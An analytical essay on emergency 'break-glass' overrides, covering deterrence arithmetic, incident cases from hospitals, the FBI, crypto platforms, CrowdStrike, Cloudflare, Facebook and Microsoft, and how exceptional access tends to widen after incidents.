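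Warning some users during access can help a limited number of checks deter more misuse. Suppose the highest possible penalty is 10b and all the records are equally tempting. With 1,800 random checks among 54,096 uses, the expected penalty is about 0.17b, so the checks deter nobody. But the system could choose at the moment of access which users to warn that a check is likely, and the reviewer could check only those users. A warning deters misuse only if the user believes the chance of a check is at least 20%, because 0.2 × 0.5 × 10b = b. So 1,800 checks are enough for up to 9,000 truthful warnings, which would deter misuse in about 17% of uses.

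The system would have to warn people before showing them the record, and the reviewer would have to do the checks, or staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Staff who see no warning would also learn that nobody will check them, so the warnings are best placed where misuse is most likely. Porto did something similar by putting its screen only on genetic reports. A doctor who went ahead there had a nearly 100% chance of being reviewed if the superior read the weekly email.

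The same penalties can put off honest users, and the inequality extends to them. Let w be the chance that a reviewer wrongly judges an honest override to be misuse. Honest users then face an expected penalty of r × w × F. If the hospital sets F just high enough to deter misuse, F = b/(r × d), and the honest user's expected penalty is

(w/d) × b.

An honest user's expected penalty doesn't depend on the review rate. If w is 1% and d is 50%, it is 2% of a snooper's gain, whether the hospital checks 3% of overrides or all of them. Under these assumptions, the hospital can reduce the burden on honest staff by making checks more accurate, for example by giving reviewers the appointment list and the duty roster, but not by checking more overrides and lowering the penalty. Even a small expected penalty can matter, because the doctor bears it while the patient gets most of the benefit of the override.

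False accusations can also outnumber correct ones when misuse is rare. If 1% of 1,800 reviewed overrides are misuse, the reviewer recognizes nine of the 18 cases but wrongly accuses about 18 honest users. About two-thirds of the accusations are false, which is a reason to ask for an explanation before imposing any penalty.

### Where penalties fail

The inequality assumes that the person who gains from misuse also bears the penalty, but a thief with a stolen password doesn't, because the log records the override under the account owner's name. Unless the police find the thief, F is zero and no review rate makes r × d × F greater than b. An AI agent with no job or license to lose raises a similar problem. Review can still shorten a thief's access if someone quickly notices the sign-in and closes the account.

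*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* discusses systems that store decryption keys so that police with legal authority can open encrypted data. If somebody secretly copies those keys, using the copies later may leave no trace to review, in which case r is zero as well. Scafuro's token avoids this by never releasing the key, provided that nobody can extract it from the device.

Penalties also have an upper limit. Suppose an employee could use an emergency account to steal $2 million. If the chance of being caught is 1.7%, the penalty would have to be as bad for the employee as losing about $120 million to deter the theft. Even if reviewers checked every use and recognized half of the misuse, it would have to be as bad as losing more than $4 million. A long prison sentence might be that bad for some people, but someone who plans to leave the country may expect to avoid it.

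A penalty that deters nearly everyone still leaves the victim with the loss when it fails. If one use in 100,000 leads to an irreversible loss of $50 million, each use carries an expected loss of $500. A second person's approval that takes $20 of working time pays for itself if it prevents one in 25 of those losses, as long as the wait does little harm. In an emergency, the wait may cost more than $500, and letting one person act alone then makes sense, with a limit on how much that person can move or delete.

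## Incident reports of overrides misused, stolen or missing

In January 2018, while a well-known Dutch patient was in the HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, 197 employees opened the patient's record. The hospital concluded that 100 of them had no right to, and later lowered the figure to 85. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the hospital €460,000 and ordered it to end the violation (*Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2019).

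### Curious staff

HagaZiekenhuis's rules allow employees to open a record only if they help treat the patient or handle the related administration, and only as far as their task requires. The Dutch health-care security standard also calls for a clear process for bypassing these rules in an emergency, so that care isn't delayed, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toegang tot digitale patiëntdossiers door medewerkers van het HagaZiekenhuis* (2019). The hospital's security policy lists an emergency-button procedure.

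The regulator fined the hospital because its record system did not meet the requirement for a second proof of identity at sign-in and the hospital did not review its logs regularly enough. It found nothing wrong with the access rules, the logging or the staff training. The figure of 85 includes all employees who opened the record without having a part in the patient's care or its administration, whether or not they used the emergency button, so it doesn't show how many people misused the button.

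At five minutes per employee, a reviewer could have checked all 197 employees' access to this record in about two working days, and between 43% and 51% of the checks would have found improper access. Random checks of ordinary records would find improper access far less often, which supports the earlier case for checking tempting records first, provided the hospital knows which patients are famous.

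In November 2020, the regulator fined OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital, €440,000 for the same two faults (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2020). Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that student workers and other employees had looked at records they did not need. The hospital automatically logged who opened each record but checked the log too seldom. A tip from a member of the public, media reports and two breach notices from the hospital prompted the investigation. OLVG admitted that its arrangements were not in order but was disappointed by the size of the fine.

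Snoopers often don't need an override. Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State agreed to pay $240,000 after 23 emergency-department security guards allegedly used their own logins to read 419 patients' records (The Hospitalist, 2023). At the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, a clerk viewed 436 patients' information through the record system's patient-lookup feature. The hospital found out because a nurse who worked with the clerk seemed to know details of a stepchild's care, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Ontario IPC Levies Second AMP Under PHIPA for Snooping in Health Records*.

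Mondaq's *Information and Privacy Commissioner Orders $2000 Penalty* reports that the Ontario regulator fined the clerk personally $2,000, or less than $5 per patient. If the chance of being caught is 1.7%, as in the earlier Norwegian example, that fine outweighs only gains of less than $34. Losing the job would probably deter a clerk much more. Fines on hospitals, by contrast, give them a reason to pay for log reviewers. The €460,000 fine would cover a reviewer costing €60,000 a year for more than seven years.

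None of these penalties was for passing a break-glass warning out of curiosity. Such cases surely happen, but ordinary access is usually easier. American hospitals typically put break-glass warnings on the records of celebrities and psychiatric patients, as well as those of employees and their relatives, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership.

Other hospitals show a warning to everyone. In one decision, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario describes a hospital whose system displays a privacy notice before an employee opens any record. Staff who see the same notice dozens of times a day will probably stop reading it, and the notice doesn't show whether a particular record is off limits. Another Ontario hospital added a warning to its login page after a clerk and a security guard looked at patients' information. According to the Commissioner, neither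 could remember which patients, and the hospital could not identify them, so it agreed to issue a general notice. A log that linked each viewing to a user and a patient would have let the hospital notify the people affected.

### Impostors with an urgent request

Police who want a customer's data from an online service normally need a subpoena or another legal order. SecurityWeek explains that when there is no time to get one, they can send an emergency data request instead. The company may then answer immediately, without additional checks that the request is legitimate. This lets someone outside the company trigger an override, often with little more proof of identity than an email address.

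Criminals have been breaking into government and police email accounts and using them to send fraudulent emergency data requests to companies. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) reports a rise in criminal forum posts about the method. In August 2023, one criminal offered lessons for $100. In March 2024, another claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. Some fake requests in December 2023 claimed that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company handed over the information immediately.

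PayPal refused one of these requests. The sender claimed to be using a treaty under which governments help each other with criminal cases, cited an investigation into child trafficking, and included a case number and a legal code. The FBI does not explain how PayPal recognized the request as false. It advises companies to look for altered signatures and logos and to check that the supposed sender would use the laws cited. A foreign police force, for example, would not attach an American subpoena.

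If a request still looks suspicious, the FBI recommends contacting both the sender and the agency. A thief who controls the sender's account can answer any email sent to it, so the company should look up the agency's phone number independently. But a company that calls only when something looks wrong will miss the best forgeries, because they raise no suspicion.

Suppose 2% of 1,000 requests are false and a phone call would expose 90% of them. Calling about every request would stop 18 false disclosures and delay the answers to 980 genuine ones. The calls are worthwhile if a typical delay does less than about 1/54 as much harm as a false disclosure. In a kidnapping, even a ten-minute delay might do more harm than that. The company can avoid most of the delay by collecting the data while someone makes the call.

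The FBI does not say how many false requests were made or how many people's data they exposed. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that the alert urged police departments and governments worldwide to secure their email systems. That would help, but the companies receiving the requests can't secure those systems, so their own defense is to verify each request.

### A vote and a council that one attacker could control

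Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, let its depositors vote on changes to its program. Cyfrin, a firm that teaches blockchain security, describes two routes for approving a change. The normal route included a waiting period to prevent hasty decisions. The emergency route shortened the wait to one day but required more votes, at least two-thirds.

In April 2022, an attacker used the emergency rule to pass a proposal that transferred the project's money to the attacker. The project lost $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million, according to Halborn's *Explained*. The attacker used borrowed money to get the necessary votes, and so held them only for a single transaction. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* points out that the program did exactly what its rules required.

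A two-thirds majority protects a project only if that majority is expensive to obtain. The Beanstalk attacker borrowed more than $1 billion, but at a fee of 0.1%, for example, the loan would cost about $1 million. Veridise traces the weakness to counting votes at the moment of the decision instead of at a fixed earlier point. If the program had counted the votes held when the proposal was made, a brief loan a day later would have added no votes. The waiting period did not prevent the theft either, although it gave other depositors a day to read the proposals. The developers used their own privileges to pause the voting program only after the theft.

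Drift, a financial platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million on April 1, 2026. The company said an attacker had rapidly taken over the "administrative powers" of its Security Council (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*). Observers suspected that the attacker had deceived people, not just broken software, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026).

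BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, concluded that the attacker had tricked two of the council's five members into approving transactions in advance and used the approvals later. Two approvals were enough because, according to Blockaid's *$285M Gone*, a planned change of members around March 27 had left the council with a 2-of-5 rule and no waiting period. Blockaid does not describe this as an emergency rule, but Drift's ordinary rule was as weak as many that other organizations reserve for emergencies.

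BlockSec and Blockaid both analyzed the case from outside. BlockSec wrote before Drift had published a full account, and Blockaid was promoting a product that it argues could have protected the platform. Still, the size of the quorum and the lack of a delay matter whichever trick the attacker used.

Suppose each of five members has a 20% chance of falling for the same deception, independently of the others. An attacker then gets at least two approvals 26% of the time and at least three 5.8% of the time. If two members are deceived but the action must wait a day, and each of the other three has an independent 50% chance of checking the pending actions, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. The delay stops the action only if someone can then cancel it.

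Approvals should also expire. On Solana, an approved transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but a feature meant for delayed transactions keeps it valid for longer. A member who approves a transaction this way may not know when it will take effect or what else will have changed by then. If an emergency approval stays valid after the emergency ends, someone else could still use it to carry out the override.

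### Fast updates that skipped the checks

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. It normally tests a new version extensively, then installs it on its own machines and those of early adopters before offering it to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) contrasts this with its faster route for updates that tell the software which new kinds of attack to look for. A program checked these updates, but CrowdStrike did not release them in stages, and customers could not delay them.

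At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike used the fast route to send out an update that crashed Windows computers. Withdrawing the update 78 minutes later protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. By July 29, about 99% of the Windows machines running the software were online again, and the remaining gap was within normal weekly variation.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 inputs the checking program expected the software to supply and the 20 it actually supplied. All earlier updates of this type, and the tests, had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to look for it. The July update required a specific value there, so the software tried to read memory it should not have.

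Four earlier updates of the same type had worked, and CrowdStrike gave this as one reason for releasing the new one. They were poor evidence because none of them used the faulty part. Even if they had been a random sample, four successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

The update that caused the crash was also not an emergency. CrowdStrike describes it as part of regular operations, meant to collect information about possible new attack methods. Delaying it a few hours would probably have done little harm. The company had built a fast route because some threats are urgent, but used it for updates that were not urgent. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that before the incident, these updates did not go through the same internal tests and reviews as the software itself.

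CrowdStrike now releases fast updates in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also corrected the mismatch, stopped the software from reading beyond the information supplied, and hired two outside firms to review the code.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on December 5, 2025, while rushing to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in widely used web software. The first change went out gradually. Engineers then noticed that an internal testing tool did not support it and turned the tool off through a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. For about 25 minutes, the older of Cloudflare's two systems for handling web traffic returned errors for customers who accounted for about 28% of that traffic, according to Cloudflare (2025).

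The second change used a "killswitch", an emergency stop for a misbehaving rule. Engineers had used the killswitch several times before and followed the written procedure, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule. The stop triggered a code error that had gone unnoticed for years, even though stopping something is usually safer than changing it. Emergency stops need to be tested on every type of target they may be used on.

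The change reached every server within a minute, and the automatic alarms went off two minutes later, so no one could have intervened in time. If Cloudflare had sent the change to 1% of its servers first and waited five minutes, the alarms would have gone off before the rest received it, and about 0.3% of the traffic would have failed instead of 28%. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's later repair plan, concedes that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases such changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong.

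### Locked out of the repair

An override can also fail because the people who need it can't reach it. On October 4, 2021, Facebook engineers ran a command meant to measure the spare capacity of the network linking the company's data centers, but it disconnected all of them. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. Communications of the ACM quotes a cybersecurity expert who found it alarming that so much could depend on a single tool.

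Facebook's other safeguards then made the outage worse. The servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook are designed to withdraw their addresses when they can't reach a data center, and all of them did so at once. Losing access to these servers also broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate, as Facebook (2021) explained the next day.

During Facebook's October 2021 outage, the company's emergency path, a separate "out-of-band" network for reaching equipment when the main one is down, also failed. Facebook did not explain why. Engineers had to travel to the data centers, which are designed to be hard to enter and whose machines are hard to modify even with physical access. Arranging secure access took extra time. The outage lasted around six hours, and employees elsewhere could not get into their offices because their digital badges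 had stopped working, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

Facebook defended the strict security as worth a slower recovery from a rare event. If the security added two hours to an outage that happens once in ten years, it would add an average of 12 minutes of outage a year, and preventing one serious break-in could easily justify that. The company could have had both strict security and a quicker repair by practicing the procedure for getting engineers in. Facebook regularly ran drills in which it shut down a service or a whole region, and credited them with helping it restart safely, but it had never rehearsed the loss of the entire network. It promised to look for ways to do so.

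Cloudflare had the same problem four years later. On November 18, 2025, a database change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's servers use to recognize bots. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the software that handles customers' traffic crashed. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that errors began at 11:28 UTC and the main repair came at 14:30, about three hours later. The company's later repair plan counts about two hours and ten minutes of significant failures.

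Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, including Access, which checks people's identities before letting them into an application. During the November outage, most people who tried to sign in through Access couldn't, though anyone already signed in stayed signed in. At 13:05, 97 minutes after the first errors, engineers made Access and the storage service it relies on bypass the failing software. Cloudflare acknowledges that both this outage and the one in December lasted longer because security systems kept its engineers from some of the tools they needed.

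Customers were also unable to log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page checked that visitors were human with another Cloudflare product, which had failed. Those who had already signed in or created an access token for their programs could still make changes. After the repair, so many people tried to log in at once that the control panel became hard to reach again for 50 minutes.

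An earlier failure in the same storage service, on June 12, 2025, had taken down Access and many other products for almost two and a half hours, as Hartman and Desai (2025) reported in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*. Anyone planning for emergencies could have concluded from it that signing in would fail whenever the storage service did.

Cloudflare had break-glass procedures, but only a handful of people could use them, and they gave access to few tools. Cloudflare's later progress report, *Code Orange*, describes new backup ways of authorizing staff for 18 important services. More than 200 employees took part in a drill on April 7, 2026.

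This repair also makes the override more attractive to a thief. In the earlier example, a thief had a 9.6% chance of getting at least one of five holders' credentials. With 50 holders, the chance would be 64%. Cloudflare doesn't say how many people can now use the emergency paths. It could limit the added risk by giving each person emergency access only to the services they work on.

### What the cases can and can't show

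The evidence for CrowdStrike's explanation of its crash is strong because outsiders can check it. The company published part of the memory record from an affected computer, and the fault recurs whenever the same software loads the same update. The evidence in the hospital and Drift cases is weaker because it depends partly on what people knew or intended. A regulator can establish that an employee had no reason to open a record, but not whether a clearer warning would have stopped the employee.

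Knowing why an override failed doesn't show how often overrides fail. Cloudflare reports that it had used its killswitch "on a number of occasions" before December but doesn't give the number. One failure in 20 uses would be a 5% failure rate and a reason to redesign the killswitch, but one in 2,000 would be a 0.05% rate and might not be.

Most successful uses of emergency overrides go unpublished. Hospitals do not announce that a doctor opened a restricted record and found a critical allergy, and companies seldom announce that an engineer used an emergency account to repair a fault. Blocked attempts at misuse are nearly as hard to count. The FBI's example of a request that PayPal refused came to light because a criminal posted photos of it on a forum.

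Organizations could publish the missing numbers without revealing anything sensitive, and their logs already contain most of them. For each year, they would need to report how many times staff used the override, how many of those uses they reviewed and how many were improper. If a hospital reviewed 300 randomly chosen overrides and found no misuse, it could be 95% confident that the true rate of misuse was below about 1%, as long as its reviewers could recognize misuse.

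## How overrides widen after incidents, and when they were narrowed

When an approval rule delays a repair, the organization can count the harm afterward, but it has almost no record of the thefts and mistakes the rule prevented. Suppose a rule causes two harmful delays a year, at 10 units of harm each, and prevents one misuse a year that would have caused 50. It prevents 30 more units of harm a year than it causes. But if managers see both delays and hear of only one prevented misuse in five, the rule appears to cause 20 units of harm a year and prevent only 10.

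If managers drop the rule, the results look good at first because the delays stop, which removes 20 units of visible loss. Misuse now causes 50 units of loss a year, but if reviewers recognize only one case in ten, managers see an average of 5.

### How an exception becomes a habit

Comparisons like this can turn an override into standing access in five steps:

1. After a costly delay, the organization lets more people use the override.
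2. Those people use it without trouble and begin to apply it to cases that are urgent but not emergencies, and later to cases that are merely inconvenient.
3. They stop thinking about the reason they give and repeat whatever wording worked last time.
4. The number of uses grows faster than the number of reviewers, so reviewers check a smaller share.
5. Staff come to depend on the override for ordinary work, and the organization makes the access permanent.

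Each step can seem harmless because people compare it with the step before. In the earlier example, where a thief has a 2% chance of getting any one person's credential, an emergency path with five holders has a 9.6% theft risk. Adding five holders after each of three incidents raises the risk to 33%, but the individual increases are 8.7, 7.8 and 7.1 percentage points, so each addition looks slightly less serious than the last.

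The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the normalization of deviance. She studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and found that NASA engineers had seen damage to the rocket joints on earlier flights and judged it acceptable because the shuttles returned safely. Each accepted flight became part of the standard for judging the next, so the engineers' idea of normal changed even though they were mostly following their procedures.

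Trouble-free uses of an override are weak evidence that it is safe. If 1% of uses are improper, there is still a 37% chance that 100 uses will all be proper. The organization may also fail to notice an improper use.

### The FBI's exigent letters

Between 2001 and 2007, a shortcut the FBI had created for an emergency became routine, spreading to more staff and to cases that were not emergencies. Agents who wanted telephone records in a national security case could send the phone company a national security letter, a formal demand that required written grounds, review by an FBI attorney, a supervisor's approval and the signature of one of a limited number of senior officials. The shortcut, called an exigent letter, skipped all four requirements. It asked for the records at once because of "exigent circumstances" and usually promised that a subpoena would follow.

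Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, traced the practice to the investigation of the September 11 attacks. An analyst whom a phone company had placed in the FBI's New York office at first supplied records in response to grand jury subpoenas. Later, to get records sooner, the FBI sent letters promising future subpoenas. In 2003, some of the New York staff moved to headquarters to help set up a unit for analyzing phone records, and the practice spread there. Employees of three phone companies also moved into the unit, with access to their companies' databases.

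From March 2003 to November 2006, the unit issued at least 722 exigent letters, which covered more than 2,000 phone numbers. Some were for urgent investigations, but many involved no emergency, and in most cases nobody had asked for the subpoena the letter mentioned. Phone company employees sometimes wrote the letters for FBI staff to sign.

Staff also requested records even less formally than by letter, using email, phone calls, conversations in person and sticky notes, for at least 3,500 numbers. In "sneak peeks", the companies' employees described what their records held on a number or let FBI staff look at the screen, often without any record of the request. One senior official compared it to "having the ATM in your living room." As with the two Norwegian overrides, staff preferred the one with fewer requirements.

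The case differs from the fourth step because the letters had no legal or supervisory review that could fall behind. The unit issued about 16 a month, few enough for one lawyer to review in a day at half an hour each. Staff told Fine's investigators that they thought someone else had approved the letters, that they had inherited the practice, or that following up wasn't their responsibility. The FBI's lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 but let the unit keep issuing them, and later told it to revise the wording.

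In 2006, after the inspector general began asking questions, the FBI issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records it already had, some of which it had held for more than three years. The law did not allow this. A retrospective review should be able to find that an override was wrong, but the FBI could use these letters only to approve what had already happened.

The law allowed phone companies to release records voluntarily in certain emergencies, but many of the exigent letters did not meet its conditions either. The unit had therefore created an unofficial override alongside the official one, which weakens any argument that staff had no lawful way to act quickly.

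The inspector general's March 2007 report on national security letters described the FBI's use of exigent letters, four years after headquarters sent the first one. The FBI then stopped sending them, trained its staff and moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices. It eventually purged the records for nearly 20% of the phone numbers in the exigent and blanket letters.

### A safeguard that Microsoft paused

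An organization can also respond to an incident by suspending a safeguard with no stated end date. Microsoft's sign-in systems use secret keys to sign the tokens that prove who a user is, so anyone who steals a key can forge tokens. Replacing the keys regularly limits how long a stolen key is useful.

Microsoft replaced these keys infrequently and by hand for consumer accounts. In 2021, it stopped replacing them after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It intended to adopt the automated process it already used for business accounts, but had not done so two years later. It also had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams that a key was getting old.

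In May 2023, a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began using a stolen key created in 2016 to read email. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business accounts too. The group got into the mail of 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and at least 391 personal accounts in the United States. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid for extra logging and written its own alerts. Microsoft disabled the key on June 24.

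The pause fits the pattern in which people notice an outage but not a stolen key. But it may not have caused the intrusion. Manual replacement had already left the key in place for about five years, so it might not have retired the key by 2023 either. The board also concluded that Microsoft does not know how the group obtained the key. An alert for any key more than two years old would have gone off in 2018, three years before the pause, and would probably have helped more than resuming manual replacement.

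### Temporary access to NHS records

In England, the Summary Care Record gives staff in other services a short version of a patient's family doctor record. During the pandemic, the health service added more details by default, including long-term conditions and significant medical history, unless the patient had already objected. NHS England (2020) announced in April 2020 that authorized staff in emergency departments, ambulances and community pharmacies, who could already open the record, would see these additions. Clinicians could see more detail of consultations, including doctors' free-text notes, through a separate service called GP Connect.

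The change let staff see more of a patient's record once they opened it, but did not loosen the emergency exception. Staff still had to ask the patient's permission, except in an emergency when the patient could not give it.

The emergency notice behind the changes expired on June 30, 2022, but the access continued. NHS Digital's *National data sharing GP Connect and Summary Care Record Additional Information* says that the notice was the quickest way to communicate the changes and that ordinary law already allowed the sharing. It also reports that the changes improved patient safety, that patients and professionals liked them, and that use of both services kept growing. NHS England extended the temporary policy while it considered a permanent one. NHS Digital's *Summary Care Records (SCR)* still lists the fuller record as the default.

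Because the access had an expiry date, someone had to decide whether to continue it, but the evidence for that decision was lopsided. Pharmacy organizations had collected case studies in their campaign to keep the access, according to Community Pharmacy England's *SCR AI changes to continue beyond COVID-19 legislation*. They could also point to a 30% rise in pharmacies' views of the record in 2020, reported in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Summary care record views in community pharmacy increased by 30% in 2020*. Pharmacists can easily describe patients whom the extra details helped, but a patient whose neighbor read those details out of curiosity usually doesn't know it happened.

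NHS Digital's explanation gives no figure for improper access. The privacy campaign group medConfidential (2025) complains that the health department and NHS England treat professionals' own assurances as proof that access is legitimate, and that it takes an active police investigation to get evidence that it isn't. The group has campaigned against this kind of data sharing, but the health service could answer the complaint by publishing the results of random checks.

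The widening may still have been right. If the old default hid facts that pharmacists needed every day, the pandemic showed that the rule was already too narrow. The health service also announced the change and honored earlier objections, whereas the FBI unit kept few records of its actions.

### Wider access in place of overrides

At Sørlandet hospital trust, the pressure for change came from complaints about frequent overrides, not from an incident. Hystad learned from the trust's final report on its new access system that the wider normal access that followed departed from the trust's own principles and those of its region.

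After a 2008 inspection in Bergen, Norway's national health inspectorate said one reason for poor control was that staff had been given wide access so they could avoid overrides. This access also had no time limit after a patient's treatment ended. Between 2005 and 2009, Norway's data protection authority found faults in access control at every hospital trust it inspected.

Complaints of this kind can make the override log look better while control gets worse. Suppose staff override 1,000 times a month and the hospital adds half of those cases to normal access. The log then shows 500 overrides, but staff can open everything they could before, and in half of the cases they no longer see a warning or give a reason. To detect widening, a reviewer has to track how many records each person can open without an override as well as the number of overrides.

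### Nuclear weapons and advance delegation

Military planners have widened overrides in anticipation of an incident. In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower approved instructions that let commanders use nuclear weapons to defend US territory against air attack. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers, describes how Eisenhower came to support broader instructions for when there was no time to reach him. A May 1957 authorization set the guidelines, and Eisenhower approved the instructions for top commanders in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

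The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on large US forces abroad. Apart from a reference to missiles, they did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on those forces. If conventional troops had overwhelmed US forces in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

Eisenhower tightened the wording as the list of cases grew. He objected to a draft that seemed to give the power to a "local commander", and he wanted to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". A 1957 draft described in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (The President and the Bomb) allowed only as many weapons as necessary and required an immediate report to the president. A 1959 memo quoted in *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* (Los Angeles Times) allowed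 their use only when urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the president". The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a substitute.

No commander ever used Eisenhower's delegation, so habit could not loosen it. Habit loosens an override when people use it often without trouble, begin to use it for routine reasons, and then neglect to review its use. A rarely used override can widen only when someone decides to widen it. But nobody outside a small group could object to such a decision, because Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and their existence did not become public until the early 1980s.

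### The waiver for autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 sets rules for weapons with some ability to act without an operator. For the systems it covers, three senior officials must approve development and three must approve fielding, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Two officials serve in both groups, so the six approvals come from four people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense alone may waive the review for "urgent military need".

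If each of the six approvals had an independent 90% chance of arriving in time, the chance of all six doing so would be only 53%. An official who needs a weapon quickly therefore has a strong reason to ask for the waiver.

It is hard to tell how often anyone has requested a waiver. Reporting on the directive's 2023 revision, Breaking Defense examined a statement that no program had been required to go through the senior review, which could mean either that no weapon had met the conditions or that every weapon that met them had received a waiver. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

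Congress has narrowed the waiver a little. An enacted law summarized by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon and give the waiver's reason and expected duration. This gives someone outside the department a record to question, though it does not end the waiver.

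The pressure in 2026 has mostly gone the other way. On June 5, a presidential memorandum on AI in national security ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the department would limit the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

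Much of the argument is about definitions. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) would update them but not replace them. A narrower definition of a covered weapon could widen the exception less visibly than any waiver, because a weapon outside the definition would need no senior review and therefore no waiver, and Congress would not be notified. Sørlandet's wider normal access similarly reduced the need for overrides.

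The meaning of "urgent" may also change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, suggests the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". If the ordinary speed of war counts as urgency, every wartime request qualifies for the waiver. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official said a human is always involved in critical decisions.

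### When incidents narrowed an override

Cloudflare changed its emergency powers in opposite directions after two outages in late 2025. It widened emergency access to its tools in response to the November lockout, and it slowed down instant changes in response to a faulty one in December.

The other incidents follow the same pattern:

| Incident | Harm that people had just seen | What the organization did |
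|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, FBI | Urgent need for phone records | Created a route without the usual approvals |
| Cloud outage, Microsoft, 2021 | Outage linked to replacing keys by hand | Stopped replacing them |
| Pandemic, NHS, 2020 | Staff treating patients without enough information | Showed a fuller record by default |
| Lockout, Cloudflare, November 2025 | Engineers kept out of their tools | Widened emergency access |
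| Inspector general's report, FBI, 2007 | Misuse of the letters | Ended the letters |
| Faulty update, CrowdStrike, 2024 | Fast release crashed computers | Released fast updates in stages |
| Instant change, Cloudflare, December 2025 | Fast release caused errors | Slowed such changes |

The organizations loosened control in the first four cases, where the visible harm came from too little access or from a safeguard, and tightened it in the last three, where the visible harm came from misuse or haste.

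Microsoft's 2024 requirement for a second proof of identity narrowed emergency access, but it also applied to ordinary administrator sign-ins, so it is poor evidence that misuse of emergency accounts leads companies to restrict them.

Even if organizations loosen overrides after delays and tighten them after misuse, overrides could still widen over time, because the harm from delays becomes visible sooner than the harm from loose controls. A lockout is obvious within minutes. The FBI's letters continued from headquarters for four years before the inspector general's report, and Microsoft's pause lasted two years before the intrusion. Suppose an organization has a serious delay every year and discovers misuse every four years. If it adds five people to the list of override users after each delay, it has to remove 20 at each discovery to return to where it began.

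CrowdStrike and Cloudflare tightened their controls quickly because the harm from rushed changes was as obvious as the harm from any delay. Leaked records and stolen credentials are harder to notice, so an override that releases information is more likely to keep widening than one that changes a live system.

### A test of the pattern

These seven cases are not a random sample, because somebody investigated or announced each of them. Inspectors general investigate overrides that widened and led to a scandal, but nobody looks into an override that stayed the same after an incident. In a random sample, seven matches out of seven would be impressive, since seven fair coin flips all match a prediction less than 1% of the time.

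Public cases can overstate how often organizations widen their overrides after an incident. Suppose 100 organizations have an incident and 20 of them widen their override afterward. If 30% of the widenings become public and 3% of the other outcomes do, the public learns of six widenings and two or three other cases. About 71% of the known cases would then be widenings, compared with 20% of all cases. Public cases can also understate widening, because a company that has just failed its customers has more reason to announce stricter controls than to disclose that it has given more people the emergency password.

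A fair test would cover organizations chosen before anyone knew what had happened to their overrides, such as every hospital in a region that uses the same record software. A year before and a year after each incident, researchers would record who could use the override, for which records, for how long, and what share of uses someone reviewed. They would take the same measurements over the same period at similar hospitals that had no incident.

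The comparison needs hospitals without an incident because overrides may widen everywhere as staff numbers and software change. If overrides rose from 15% to 20% of record views at hospitals with an incident and from 15% to 18% at the others, the incident would account for two points of the five-point rise. Researchers should also measure normal access so that they don't mistake a change like Sørlandet's for a narrowing.

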